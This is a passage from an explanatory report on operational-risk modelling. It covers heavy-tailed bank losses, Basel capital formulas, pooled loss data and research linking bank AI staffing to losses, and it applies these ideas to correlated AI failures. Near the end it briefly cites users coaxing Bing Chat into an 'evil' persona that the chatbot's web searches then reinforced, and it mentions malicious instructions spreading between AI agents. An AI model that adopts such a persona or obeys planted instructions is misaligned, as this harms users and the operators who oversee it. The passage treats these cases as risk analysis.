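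The value of ξ can matter much more than the number of losses. Böcker and Klüppelberg compare the 99.9% quantile with the most likely size of the year's largest loss. For Pareto severities, the ratio depends on ξ but not on the number of losses. It is 524 if ξ is about 0.83, 2,000 if ξ = 1 and about 15,500 if ξ = 1.25. If a company's largest loss in an ordinary year is $100,000, its 99.9% quantile could be $52 million, $200 million or $1.5 billion for these three values of ξ.

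### Leaving out the small losses

Banks often ignored losses below their reporting threshold because they thought rare, heavy-tailed losses determined most of their capital. We can test this on the worked example by removing the small losses and keeping everything else the same. This reduces only the mean correction. The single-loss term doesn't change, because large losses are as frequent as before.

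| Losses left out | Share of all losses | Share of average annual loss | Fall in 99.9% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $10,000 | 88% | 20% | About 2.5% |
| Below $20,000 | 93% | 31% | About 4% |
| Below $100,000 | 99% | 62% | About 8% |

A bank that ignored every loss below $100,000 would miss 99% of its losses and more than half of its average cost, but its estimate of the 99.9% quantile would be only about 8% too low. Preventing those losses would therefore lower the quantile by only about 8%, while halving the frequency of losses of every size would lower it by about 30%.

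If AI incidents are independent and their severities are heavy-tailed, another thousand invented refund policies add little more than their own cost to a very bad year. This is the strongest case against the claim that minor failures drive tail risk. If we add System A's 100,000 ten-dollar failures to the bank's losses, the 99.9% quantile of those losses rises by about $1 million, which is what the failures cost in any other year. An operator could save money by spending heavily to prevent them, but its chance of ruin would barely change.

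This argument covers only what small losses contribute to the total. They may still be needed to estimate the severity curve. An ordinary lognormal curve fitted only to the recorded losses gives too low a quantile, as Luo, Shevchenko and Donnelly (2007) also found in *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty*. With a $10,000 threshold in the worked example, the recorded losses cover a much narrower range on a logarithmic scale, so the estimate of σ falls from 2 to about 0.85. The estimated 99.9% quantile is then roughly a quarter of the true one. Leaving the losses below $10,000 out of the total would have lowered the quantile by only 2.5%.

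Starting the fitted curve at the threshold usually has the opposite effect. Luo and colleagues found that it overstated the quantile in most cases, sometimes by about 100%. A curve that correctly allows for the missing losses avoids both biases, but when the threshold is high, the fit can be unstable or give unrealistic parameters.

Capping the size of each loss has a very different effect from removing the small ones. If the bank in the example capped every loss at $100,000, its average annual loss would fall by only about a quarter, but its 99.9% quantile would fall by about 80%, to roughly $1.1 million. The capped severities are light-tailed, so the normal formula estimates this quantile to within about 10%, and the number of ordinary losses again determines how bad the worst year is.

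## What do bank loss records show about small and large losses?

Real bank losses are more concentrated in the largest events than the losses in the worked example, where the largest 1.6% make up about 44% of the average annual loss. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 10.6 million losses, worth €59.6 billion, submitted by 119 banks. The largest 1.6%, those of €20,000 or more, made up 90% of that amount.

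| Size of loss | Number of losses | Share of number | Total amount | Share of amount | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under €20,000 | 10.4 million | 98.4% | €5.9 billion | 9.9% | About €570 |
| €20,000 or more, except the 20 largest | 171,862 | 1.6% | €36.1 billion | 60.6% | About €210,000 |
| The 20 largest | 20 | 0.0002% | €17.6 billion | 29.5% | €880 million |

Most banks sent records for at least 2005 to 2007. The data stop too early to reflect the financial crisis.

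The figures for small losses are too low, because only ten banks reported a threshold of zero for recording losses, and the Committee removed records in which a bank had added many small losses together. But even with the missing losses included, losses of €20,000 or more would probably still make up most of the total. For smaller losses to make up half, they would have to come to about nine times what the banks recorded.

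The records also give a rough idea of how heavy the tail is. At the median bank, one in 20 of the losses of €20,000 or more exceeded about €418,000, or 21 times the threshold. If these losses followed a Pareto distribution starting at €20,000, that point would be 20^ξ times the threshold, so ξ would be about 1. The same calculation gives values of ξ from 0.80 to 1.15 for the middle half of banks. If two banks had the same largest loss in an ordinary year but their values of ξ differed by that much, their 99.9% quantiles could differ more than tenfold. The estimate is crude because it uses a point well below the largest losses, and the distribution of the largest losses may have a different shape.

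### Why a typical bank's own records can mislead

The share of money lost in small events differed greatly between regions. The table gives this share for losses under €20,000, first for the median bank and then for all banks in the region combined, calculated from the Committee's totals.

| Region | Median bank | All banks combined | Reporting thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 75% | 16% | All below €1,000 |
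| Brazil and India | 46% | 45% | Below €1,000 |
| Australia | 29% | 8% | Varied |
| Europe | 24% | 5% | Mostly below €5,000 |
| North America | 8% | 9% | Mostly €5,000 to €10,000 |

Higher thresholds in North America explain part of the difference from Japan. Relative to their size, Japanese banks also had far fewer losses of €20,000 or more.

Small losses made up 75% of the amount lost at the median Japanese bank but only 16% of the amount lost by all Japanese banks together. Thresholds can't explain this gap, which arises because a few banks had losses large enough to outweigh everyone else's small ones. Large losses are rare, so most banks can go several years without one, and during those years small losses make up most of what they lose. A bank in this position could keep accurate records and still learn little from them about its worst year.

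The size of large losses varied less between regions than their frequency did. Each year, the median bank had 0.82 losses of €20,000 or more per €1 billion of assets, and the middle half of banks ranged from 0.36 to 1.66. Relative to their assets, Japanese banks had far fewer of these losses than banks in other regions, while banks in North America, Brazil and India had more than other regions. The distributions of loss size were broadly similar, although that comparison leaves out banks with fewer than 20 such losses.

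The size of losses depended much more on the type of business. In corporate finance, which includes advising companies and helping them issue shares, one in 20 losses of €20,000 or more exceeded €4.7 million at the median bank. The next highest figure was about €728,000, for trading and sales. Retail banking accounted for 56% of the losses of €20,000 or more but only 32% of their total value.

### Which failures cost the most?

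Of bank losses of €20,000 or more, failures in dealings with clients and in business practices made up 18% of these losses by number and 52% of the total amount lost. This category includes unsuitable sales, breaches of privacy, market manipulation and defective products. Its average loss was about five times the average for all other categories.

A few banks with very large losses produced this result. At the median bank, errors in processing transactions cost more. The North American total for 2002 was especially high because some banks' corporate clients had committed accounting fraud.

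The most expensive category can also change from one period to the next. Damage to physical assets made up 29% of the amount lost in an earlier exercise covering 2001, largely because of the September 11 attacks, but only 1% in the 2008 exercise. External fraud and processing errors were the most common categories both times. Records from around a hundred banks were therefore enough to identify the most frequent kinds of failure, but not to predict which kind would cost the most in the next few years.

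### What a loss record contains

For each loss, the Committee asked banks when the event happened, when they discovered it and when it had a financial impact. It also asked for a reference number, the business line, the event type and the gross amount. Banks gave the amount left after recoveries other than insurance, and listed any insurance payment separately. *C 17.02*, a UK supervisory template for large losses, has similar fields and adds the legal entity and a description.

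Suppose a bank miscalculates a fee in 2024, notices in 2025 and pays €2 million in refunds in 2026. If it recovers €300,000 from a software supplier, the gross loss is €2 million and the net loss is €1.7 million. An analyst who counts losses by date of occurrence would assign this one to 2024, but data collected that year would not include it, so loss totals for recent years can be too low.

Insurance made little difference to total losses. At the median bank, 2.1% of losses led to an insurance payment. Those payments covered about three-quarters of the amount lost in those cases, but only about 3% of the bank's total losses.

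A record of this kind doesn't show whether AI was involved. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, the rules now in force, lists "model errors" under product flaws and "model / system misoperation" under transaction processing. A loss from a faulty pricing model could therefore be recorded under product flaws, and a loss from an AI agent that pays the wrong supplier under transaction processing. If a criminal used AI to impersonate a customer, the bank would record the loss as external fraud. Anyone who wanted to total the losses involving AI would have to read the descriptions of individual losses.

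Changes in recording can also look like changes in risk. When banks start collecting loss data, their quarterly counts tend to fluctuate, so the Committee chose a stable period for each bank before calculating frequencies. External fraud fell from 44% of losses in the earlier exercise to 26% in 2008. The Committee thought this might be because many banks recorded fraud first and only later began to record other types of loss. Similarly, banks that used their own capital models reported two to three times as many losses of €1 million or more, relative to their size, as other banks. These banks were generally larger and more complex, but they also had better-established records.

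### How banks pool their losses

Many banks share their losses through ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service*, which is open only to ORX members. Banks upload their losses every quarter in a common format. ORX checks the data and lets participants download individual events without the banks' names. ORX's *Operational risk loss data exchange* also includes a service for insurers and six regional services.

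Laycock (2011), in *Operational Risk Reporting Standards*, describes how ORX kept the data consistent and confidential. Members sent their full loss history each quarter so they could correct old records. ORX ran tests on the data, and the accounting firm PwC contacted banks about questionable entries. Banks reported the country of each loss but received only regional data, which made it harder to identify a competitor. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025), the current edition, lists causes as well as event types and includes "risk theme flags" that let banks classify events in more detail.

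ORX's pool of loss data has grown since its first report, which covered 36 institutions and 63,554 events worth €21.8 billion, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. The database behind ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) contains 1,292,110 events worth €674 billion, an average of about €520,000 each. The 2026 report uses data from 79 banks to compare losses between 2020 and 2025.

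Banks' total losses have fallen in recent years. ORX's *Global banks report lowest financial losses in a decade* (2024) reports that they fell 32% in 2023, mostly because losses from improper business or market practices dropped to €3.2 billion, compared with an average of €8.5 billion over the previous five years. ORX reported total losses of €13.8 billion for 2024, compared with an average of €23.8 billion over the previous five years. In 2025 the total reached a five-year low, although the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled.

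External fraud shows that the number of events can be a poor guide to the amount lost. The number of events peaked at 39,651 in 2022, but banks lost the most money in 2020, at €6.8 billion. In the other years from 2019 to 2024, they lost an average of €2.9 billion a year. ORX attributes some of the high counts to frequent, low-value frauds, such as tricking customers into authorising a payment to a criminal.

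### Did banks with more AI staff lose more?

McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, tested whether US banks that invested more in AI had higher operational losses. They studied 36 large bank holding companies, which held about 82% of the industry's assets at the end of 2018. Their data covered 259,408 losses from 2010 to 2018 that the companies had reported confidentially to the Federal Reserve, whereas a commercial database used by an earlier researcher had about 7,300.

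These losses were also very concentrated. McLemore and Mihov ranked them by size relative to the bank's assets. On average, the top 1% made up 82% of quarterly losses relative to assets, and the bottom 90% made up only 7%.

The event types don't identify losses that involved AI, so McLemore and Mihov compared banks instead. They measured AI investment by the share of a bank's US employees who had AI skills, which other researchers had estimated from online CVs and job advertisements. The average share was 0.065%, and the standard deviation was 0.107 percentage points, which is about 54 people at a bank with 50,000 employees.

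Banks with a share of AI staff one standard deviation higher had quarterly losses that were 24% higher relative to their assets. That comes to about $12 million a quarter for the median bank, which had $174 billion in assets. The comparison adjusted for size, growth, profitability, patents and several other differences between banks.

Each standard deviation increase in AI staff was associated with an estimated 17% or so more losses per quarter and a 13% higher average loss. The increase was greater for the largest losses, ranging from 22% for the top 10% to 30% for the top 1%.

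Nearly all of the increase in losses came from large events. McLemore and Mihov ran the same analysis on total losses and on tail losses alone, so the two estimates can be compared directly. The top 1% of events account for 84% of the increase in losses relative to assets, and the bottom 90% account for about 4%. If AI did cause the increase, a bank that looked only at its routine losses would have missed most of it.

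#### Was AI the cause?

A bank with high losses might hire AI specialists to reduce them, which would produce the same correlation even if AI caused no losses. To deal with this, McLemore and Mihov used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how much a bank invests in AI but doesn't affect its losses in any other way.

McLemore and Mihov's instrument was the share of a bank's science and engineering staff in 2010 who had graduated from universities already strong in AI research. Companies tend to keep recruiting from the same universities, so when commercial interest in AI took off around 2012, banks with these connections could hire AI specialists more easily. McLemore and Mihov used the connections to predict each bank's share of AI staff. Banks with a higher predicted share had higher losses, and the estimated effect was about twice as large as in the simple comparison.

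This is evidence of causation only if the university connections affected losses through AI alone. Graduates of the same universities might also have helped banks expand into complicated products or adopt other new technology. The result held when McLemore and Mihov allowed for connections to universities strong in other areas of computer science, for losses before 2010 and for local labour markets. But each bank has a single value for the instrument, based on its staff in 2010, so the test depends on differences between only 36 banks.

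Losses rose about a year after a bank increased its share of AI staff, while increases made two to three years earlier had no detectable effect. McLemore and Mihov conclude that the extra losses were probably temporary, as banks connected AI to old systems and staff learned to use it. This is plausible, but it is harder to reconcile with the main finding that banks with more AI staff had higher losses throughout the period. Both could be true if those banks kept adding AI staff and so kept running into new transition problems.

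McLemore and Mihov also found that future increases in AI staff were not significantly related to current losses, and they take this to rule out losses having led to AI hiring. The evidence is too weak for that, because the estimate for hiring in the following year was positive and, in some versions, only narrowly missed the usual 10% cut-off for statistical significance.

#### Which losses rose, and at which banks?

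Three types of loss had a statistically significant relationship with AI staff: external fraud, client and business-practice failures, and system failures. Client and business-practice failures accounted for about 35% of the estimated increase, external fraud for about 25%, and system failures for only 1%. The estimates for processing errors and internal fraud were much larger than the estimate for system failures, but were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

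McLemore and Mihov suggest several possible explanations for the difference between banks. For example, AI systems can give criminals new ways into a bank, and a lending model trained on biased decisions can lead to lawsuits and fines. But the study doesn't trace individual losses to an AI system.

The link between AI staff and losses seemed to depend heavily on risk management. McLemore and Mihov used an index of how strong and independent a bank's risk managers were. More AI staff went with higher losses among banks in the lower half of the index, but the estimates imply that it went with lower losses in the upper half. This result is less certain than the main one because the index covered only 17 of the 36 banks and ended in 2013, so they reused the 2013 scores for the next five years.

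#### How far do the results apply?

The share of AI staff is an imperfect measure of AI use. A bank that buys a fraud-detection system from a supplier may use AI heavily without employing specialists, while another bank's specialists may work on projects that never go live. The measure could also reflect a general willingness to try new technology. The estimated effect fell by about a third but remained significant when each bank was compared with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between banks.

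The data end in 2018, before banks could use today's generative AI models or AI agents. ORX's later figures don't show losses rising as these tools spread. ORX thinks digital processes may have helped reduce the most severe losses. But the fall in conduct losses had a large effect on the total and could hide an increase due to AI.

McLemore and Mihov also left out every loss below $20,000, because that was the highest reporting threshold among the banks. Failures like System A's would be missing from the data unless the bank had grouped them into a single event. The study links AI staff to more losses above $20,000, including very large ones, but it can't show whether the banks with the most minor AI failures also had the largest losses.

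## How reliable were banks' estimates of rare losses?

Banks could not reliably estimate a one-in-a-thousand-year loss because they had only ten to fifteen years of records. Greselin, Piacenza and Zitikis (2019) explain in *Practice Oriented and Monte Carlo Based Estimation of the Value-at-Risk* that a bank would need about 1,000 years of losses to read the 99.9% quantile from data without extrapolating. Even 1,000 years would produce only about one loss of the relevant size, so Shevchenko and Peters put the requirement for a precise estimate at 100,000 years.

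The rest had to come from a fitted curve. Suppose a bank's losses have the lognormal severities of the worked example, and the bank knows that they are lognormal. It records all its losses, ten a year for ten years, which gives it 100. By the single-loss approximation, its true 99.9% quantile is about $1.7 million. But if many such banks each estimated μ and σ from their own 100 losses, 95% of their estimates of that quantile would fall between about $0.6 million and $5.1 million. With 100 losses a year instead of ten, the true figure is $5.1 million and the range is $3.4 million to $7.5 million.

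A reporting threshold makes the problem worse. When the small losses are missing, a curve with a lower μ and a higher σ can fit the remaining losses almost as well, although it has a much heavier tail. *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015) gives a disguised example from a US bank that used a lognormal curve for one category of loss. Several pairs of μ and σ fitted the data nearly equally well, but one pair implied capital of $500 million, another $1 billion and another $5 billion.

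### One parameter, one loss, one choice of curve

The shape parameter ξ has an even larger effect. A bank that has ten losses a year above $100,000 will have 100 of them after ten years. If losses above that threshold follow a Pareto distribution with a true ξ of 1, the bank's estimate of ξ will usually fall between 0.8 and 1.2, but the quantiles calculated from those two values differ by a factor of 40.

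| Estimated ξ | 99.9% quantile of annual loss |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | $160 million |
| 0.9 | $400 million |
| 1.0 | $1 billion |
| 1.1 | $2.5 billion |
| 1.2 | $6.3 billion |

By the single-loss approximation, without the mean correction, the quantile is $100,000 × 10,000^ξ, so an error in ξ goes into the exponent.

One new loss can change the estimate a lot. The Hill method, a common way to estimate ξ, divides each loss by the threshold and averages the logarithms of the results. Suppose a bank's first 100 losses give exactly ξ = 1, and it then loses $100 million in one event, which its model implies should happen about once a century. The estimate of ξ rises only to 1.06, but the 99.9% quantile, which sets the capital requirement, rises from $1 billion to about $1.7 billion.

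The estimate of ξ also depends on the threshold. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) describes the usual practice of trying many thresholds and looking for a range over which the estimate stays steady, but some data sets have no such range.

Statisticians often remove outliers or give them less weight so that a few odd observations don't distort the fit. Ames and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify here, because the outliers that make the estimate unstable are also the observations with the most information about the tail.

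A severe loss at one bank also raised the capital requirements of others, because most banks used pooled data for their severe losses. Fines for rigging Libor, a benchmark interest rate, could largely determine the capital figure of a bank that had never helped to set the rate. ORX had removed the descriptions of events to protect its members' identities, so a bank had little evidence to argue that a loss was irrelevant to it. Depending on the category it was assigned to, a loss might leave the estimate unchanged or multiply it.

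Ames and colleagues also complained that models fitted to past losses left out the repairs that followed. Banks usually fix the weakness that allowed a big loss, so these models raised required capital just when the risk may have fallen.

Choosing the wrong type of curve can distort an estimate more than any of these problems, as the earlier comparison of lognormal and generalised Pareto severities showed. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind the generalised Pareto distribution, doesn't always solve the problem. Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger found that its approximation improves extremely slowly for the g-and-h distribution, a stretched and skewed version of the normal curve that other researchers had proposed for bank losses.

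### When the average loss is infinite

Banks faced a practical possibility that their loss distributions had infinite means, which happens with a generalised Pareto severity when ξ is 1 or more. Chen and Wang report that in 2004 Moscadelli estimated the tails for eight business lines, using data the Basel Committee had collected. His estimates correspond to ξ values from about 0.83 to 1.43. Six were above 1, but only two were significantly so in the statistical sense. For most of the business lines, the pooled records of many banks were not enough to establish whether the mean loss was finite.

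In *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (2006), Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin drew attention to the consequences of such heavy tails for the loss distribution approach (LDA). They focused especially on diversification and on the use of extreme value theory with such data.

If ξ is 1.25, the mean loss is infinite, so a bank's average loss is not a useful estimate. It will typically rise by about 80% when the bank collects ten times as many losses. Conditional value at risk is also infinite, so it can't show how large the losses beyond the quantile are likely to be. If even one cell has an infinite mean, so does the whole bank, even when the other 55 cells have finite means.

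Diversification can also increase the capital needed if losses are heavy-tailed enough. Combining two identical, independent Pareto risks doubles the number of losses, which multiplies an extreme quantile by about 2^ξ. If ξ = 0.5, a bank with both risks needs about 30% less capital than two banks with one risk each need in total. If ξ = 1.25, it needs about 19% more. Embrechts et al. give an infinite-mean example in which the quantile of the sum is larger than the sum of the quantiles at every level.

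No bank can lose an infinite amount, because there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang accept this objection to infinite-mean models but argue that the models often fit the data better, and that capping the losses can also produce misleading results. A cap makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on the cap, which the analyst can't determine from the loss records. With a minimum loss of $100,000 and ξ = 1.25, a cap of $1 billion gives an average loss of about $2.8 million, while a cap of $100 billion gives about $7.5 million.

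### Two methods, one set of losses

Banks' estimates had sources of error besides small samples. In *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020) had data on over 700,000 losses that 74 large banks reported to ORX, far more than any single bank could use. They estimated the 99.9% quantile for all the banks together in two ways. The first, which they call the analytical method, used the historical mean and standard deviation of losses. The second was a version of the loss distribution approach, with Poisson counts and a generalised Pareto distribution for the average loss in a period.

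| Method | Expected annual loss | 99.9% quantile | Quantile as share of 2017 gross income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | €23.8 billion | €56.7 billion | 5.7% |
| Loss distribution approach | €44.8 billion | €117.5 billion | 11.8% |

The two methods' estimates of the quantile differ by a factor of two, and their estimates of the average annual loss differ by nearly as much. The first method takes its average from the loss records, so the fitted distribution implies an average annual loss almost twice the recorded one. Both quantile estimates were below 15% of gross income, the charge under the simplest of the older Basel rules.

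Other findings in the same paper suggest that a ten-year record is less informative than it looks. On average, an event appeared in a bank's accounts 435 days after it happened. For failures in dealings with clients and in business practices, which caused the largest losses, the average was 827 days. Losses also rose after credit booms, so a bank's estimate depended partly on which part of the credit cycle its records covered.

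### Why the Basel Committee gave up on internal models

In its consultation paper *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), the Basel Committee proposed removing internal models from the capital rules for operational risk. It considered the models "unduly complex" and thought they had made capital requirements vary too much, leaving some banks with too little capital. It added that banks' modelling practices differed so widely that their results were hard to compare, which had eroded confidence in capital ratios generally.

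Ames and colleagues collected figures showing that operational risk made up an average of 13% of risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements are based, at 16 large banks in Europe, Australia and Canada in 2012. At eight large US banks in 2014, the median was 24%. US banks faced larger legal penalties, but US supervisors also tied models closely to recorded losses and were reluctant to let scenarios or better controls reduce the estimates. Ames and colleagues thought more conservative models were a likelier explanation than US banks having twice the risk.

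### The formula that replaced them

The Basel Committee's final formula starts from the size of the bank's business and adjusts for its past losses. It has three parts.

The business indicator component (BIC) is calculated from the business indicator, an income-based measure of a bank's size that comes mostly from three-year averages of interest, fees and trading results. The BIC is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, plus 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, plus 18% of anything above that. A bank with an indicator of €10 billion has a BIC of €120 million plus €1.35 billion, or €1.47 billion.

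The loss component, LC, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years.

The internal loss multiplier, ILM, links the two:

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

Capital is BIC × ILM. If the bank in the example loses €98 million a year on average, its LC equals its BIC of €1.47 billion, so the multiplier (ILM) is 1 and its capital is €1.47 billion. If its average losses double, the multiplier rises to 1.24 and its capital to about €1.82 billion. A bank with no losses would have a multiplier of 0.54.

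The multiplier depends only on the total lost, and the calculation uses no quantile. One loss of €980 million would double the example bank's ten-year average, and so would 49,000 separate losses of €20,000. If those 49,000 losses were €19,000 each, they would fall below the reporting threshold and have no effect. The final version gives every recorded euro the same weight, whereas the 2016 proposal treated large losses as stronger evidence of risk. The proposal multiplied the part of average annual losses that came from events above €100 million by 19, the part from events between €10 million and €100 million by 14, and the rest by 7.

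### Supervisors who ignore past losses

The Committee lets national supervisors set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, which removes past losses from the calculation. Several large jurisdictions have done so, according to ORX's tracker.

| Jurisdiction | Start date | Do past losses affect capital? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | January 2023 | No |
| Canada | February 2023 | Yes, with exceptions for smaller banks |
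| Singapore | July 2024 | Yes, optional for smaller banks |
| European Union | January 2025 | No |
| Switzerland | January 2025 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | No |
| India | Not confirmed | Yes, except at smaller banks |
| United States | Not confirmed | No, as proposed in September 2024 |

As of December 2026, the EU's rules are almost two years old and the UK's are due to start on 1 January 2027. The tracker's latest US entry is the September 2024 proposal, which revised an earlier proposal that would have counted past losses.

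The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, gave reasons that apply well beyond banking. It thought rare, severe events were generally poor predictors of other rare events because they differ so much from one another. It also thought old losses become less informative as a bank's business changes, yet the formula gives a loss from nine years ago the same weight as one from last year. Finally, the multiplier rises more slowly than losses do, so the regulator preferred to deal with banks with very large losses through its separate reviews of individual firms.

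### Should regulators have standardised the models instead?

In *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (2016), Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues argued that regulators should keep banks' internal models but require banks to build them in more similar ways. They accepted that the models' results were hard to compare, but thought the proposed formula was too simple and would be unstable.

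To test the stability of the proposed capital formula, researchers simulated 1,000 years of losses for a small, a medium and a large bank. Each bank had about 990 routine losses a year and ten from a heavy-tailed distribution, and its size and risk stayed constant. Its required capital could still more than double from one year to the next. Of two banks with identical risks, one could therefore have to hold more than twice as much capital as the other, which is the kind of variation the Committee wanted to eliminate.

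They also objected that the formula assumed a common pattern of losses for all banks, whatever their business or country, and discarded some of the information that internal models had used. The Committee had itself used models to derive an earlier version of the formula. It fitted severity distributions to many banks' losses and estimated each bank's 99.9% quantile with the single-loss approximation.

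Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, reached similar conclusions. All three worked for banks that the change would affect. They calculated that the capital required of two equally large banks at opposite extremes of risk could differ by at most 50% under the proposal, but by a factor of more than 30 under a value-at-risk model. In their simulations, the proposed formula's results also varied more than those of a simple internal model, mainly because banks with similar losses can have very different incomes.

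That comparison favoured internal models because it left out the error from choosing the wrong curve. The simulated losses were lognormal, and the internal model fitted a lognormal curve to them. A factor of 30 between a safe bank and a risky one is useful only if the model can distinguish them. For the US bank, the same data supported figures that differed by a factor of ten.

Both critiques concern the 2016 proposal. The final formula dropped the extra weights, so it should react less to a single huge loss. Where supervisors set the multiplier to 1, past losses can't cause instability. But the other objection then becomes stronger, because two banks with the same business indicator must hold the same capital even if one has lost ten times as much.

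Ames and colleagues had suggested two compromises a year earlier. Regulators could set the shape of the severity distribution from industry-wide data and let each bank estimate only its scale. Or banks could estimate a less extreme quantile, such as 95%, and regulators could set a multiplier to reach the required level. Either would have made banks easier to compare and reduced the effect of a single loss, but banks and regulators still wouldn't have known the true tail. If regulators had fixed the shape ξ at 1 when it was really 1.2, every bank like the one in the table above would have held about a sixth of the capital it needed.

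The Committee's case on comparability is strong, and its critics are right that the replacement measures a bank's size far better than its risk. Standardised models would have been more sensitive to differences between banks, but many of the differences they picked up would have been due to chance.

### What banks kept

The failure was in using an extreme quantile to set capital. Banks had to estimate precisely, from a small set of records, the size of losses that the records didn't contain, and billions of dollars in capital depended on the result. Banks still collect these records, and the Basel Committee's disclosure requirements apply even where the multiplier is fixed at 1. The 2024 US proposal would stop past losses from affecting capital, yet it would explicitly require banks to record descriptions of losses above $20,000.

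Scenarios have survived for a similar reason. Ames and colleagues found that when experts meet to work through a possible disaster, they often notice new ways to prevent it, which is useful even if nobody believes the probability they assign to it. A working party of UK actuaries suggests in *Validating Operational Risk Models* (Acharyya, Couper and colleagues, 2023) that firms may gain more from using loss data and scenarios in everyday management than from the capital figures. It also recommends that firms compare their methods and results with those of other firms through surveys by ORX and by ORIC, a similar association made up mainly of insurers. Such a comparison can show that a firm's estimate is unusually high or low, though all the firms may be wrong about the tail.

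Acharyya and colleagues advise anyone checking a firm's data to ask whether it includes near misses and errors that happened to make money, since both reveal weak controls without producing a loss. They also advise looking at the firm's culture. If staff are afraid to admit mistakes, the firm will record fewer losses than it suffers, and any model built on those records will understate the risk.

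## How do small failures with one cause become one large loss?

Suppose an AI system handles a million customer interactions a year. Each has a 0.1% chance of failing, and a failure costs $50. On average, the system fails 1,000 times a year, and those failures cost $50,000. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of the annual cost is only about $1,600, so the 99.9% quantile is about $55,000.

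Now add a 0.5% chance each year that a faulty update raises the failure rate to 20% for the whole year. A year like that brings about 200,000 failures and costs $10 million, although each failure still costs only $50. The average annual loss becomes

99.5% × $50,000 + 0.5% × $10 million = $99,750

| Measure | Independent failures only | With the faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single failure | $50 | $50 |
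| Average annual loss | $50,000 | $99,750 |
| 99% quantile of annual loss | $53,700 | $54,100 |
| 99.9% quantile of annual loss | $55,000 | About $10 million |

The average only doubles, but the 99.9% quantile rises by a factor of about 180. The faulty update happens once in 200 years on average, so the worst year in a thousand almost certainly includes one. The 99% quantile barely changes, because 199 years out of 200 have no faulty update.

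If the chance of a faulty update were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the 99.9% quantile would fall back to about $55,000. The operator's own records give little evidence about which probability is right. After ten years, the operator would have recorded about 10,000 failures, but even if the probability were 0.5%, there would be a 95% chance that the faulty update had never occurred.

Halving the everyday failure rate would save the operator about $25,000 a year but leave the 99.9% quantile at about $10 million.

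### Ways to model dependence

The faulty update is an example of a common-shock model, in which losses are independent except when an occasional shock hits many users at once. The analyst has to supply the rate of shocks, the share of users each shock reaches and the loss per user. Users can share a large risk even when their failure counts are only weakly correlated. Suppose two companies each have ten AI failures a year on average, and one of the ten is an outage at a shared supplier that hits both. If the counts are Poisson, the correlation between them is only 0.1. But if the outage costs each company a thousand times as much as any of its other failures, the two companies share nearly all of their tail risk.

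A model with a shared random failure rate has no distinct shocks. The rate itself varies from year to year, perhaps because the provider changes the model or users start giving it harder tasks, and everyone faces the same rate in a given year. Given that rate, failures are independent. If N is the number of failures in n interactions and P is the year's failure rate, then

Var[N] = n × E[P(1 − P)] + n² × Var[P]

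The first term is the ordinary randomness of independent failures. The second grows with the square of n, so adding more users doesn't average it away. Suppose the failure rate in the example still averages 0.1% but varies between years with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. The standard deviation of the annual loss then rises from about $1,600 to about $25,000. If the rate follows a gamma distribution, the 99.9% quantile of the annual loss is roughly $160,000, three times the figure for independent failures. Yet the correlation between any two interactions is only 0.00025, too small for anyone to notice by comparing individual failures.

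Estimating this model requires many years of data. A million interactions from one year measure that year's failure rate very well, but they provide only one observation for estimating how the rate varies between years.

Copulas are a more general way to model dependence. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. If F and G are the distributions of annual loss at two companies, the chance that the first loses no more than x and the second no more than y is C(F(x), G(y)), where C is the copula. Banks often used copulas to combine their cells because they could keep the distribution for each cell and choose the dependence between cells separately.

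That choice matters most in the tail. Suppose two companies' losses have a correlation of 0.5 on the copula's underlying scale, and one of them has its one-in-a-thousand-year loss. If the companies were independent, the other would have a 0.1% chance of an equally rare loss in the same year. The chance is about 5% with a Gaussian copula, whose dependence structure comes from the normal distribution, and about 25% with a t copula with four degrees of freedom, which allows for more joint extremes. The two copulas give similar results in ordinary years, so a short record can't show which one is right. A copula also doesn't explain why the losses coincide.

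In a self-exciting model, each loss makes another one more likely for a while. The usual version is the Hawkes process, in which the rate of losses at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ αe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the background rate, and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of all past losses. Each loss raises the rate by α, and the effect fades at rate β. On average, one loss directly triggers m = α/β others. The average number of losses is 1/(1 − m) times the background number, so it doubles if m = 0.5 and rises tenfold if m = 0.9. Over long periods, the variance of the count is 4 times its mean if m = 0.5 and 100 times its mean if m = 0.9. The model assumes that m is below 1, because otherwise the losses would multiply without limit.

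Trout and colleagues describe an AI failure of this type. In early 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing Chat to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the persona easier to bring out again.

Their list of sources of accumulation risk (insurers' term for many policies exposed to one source of loss) roughly matches these models. A common-shock model suits a single point of failure, such as one of the three cloud companies that provide about 60% of the computing infrastructure for AI agents. A shared random rate better suits a court ruling that makes every company using AI more liable. A self-exciting model suits a malicious instruction that spreads from one AI agent to the next. Counts alone may not distinguish these cases, since all of them produce clusters of losses. But the remedies differ, because stopping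 the spread between agents would not fix a fault they all had from the start.

### One event or 200,000?

Under the Basel grouping rule, the losses from a common shock count as one large loss. Suppose an analyst has 200 years of records for the AI system in the example, including one faulty update. The total loss is the same whether or not the analyst groups the losses from that update, but the results are very different.

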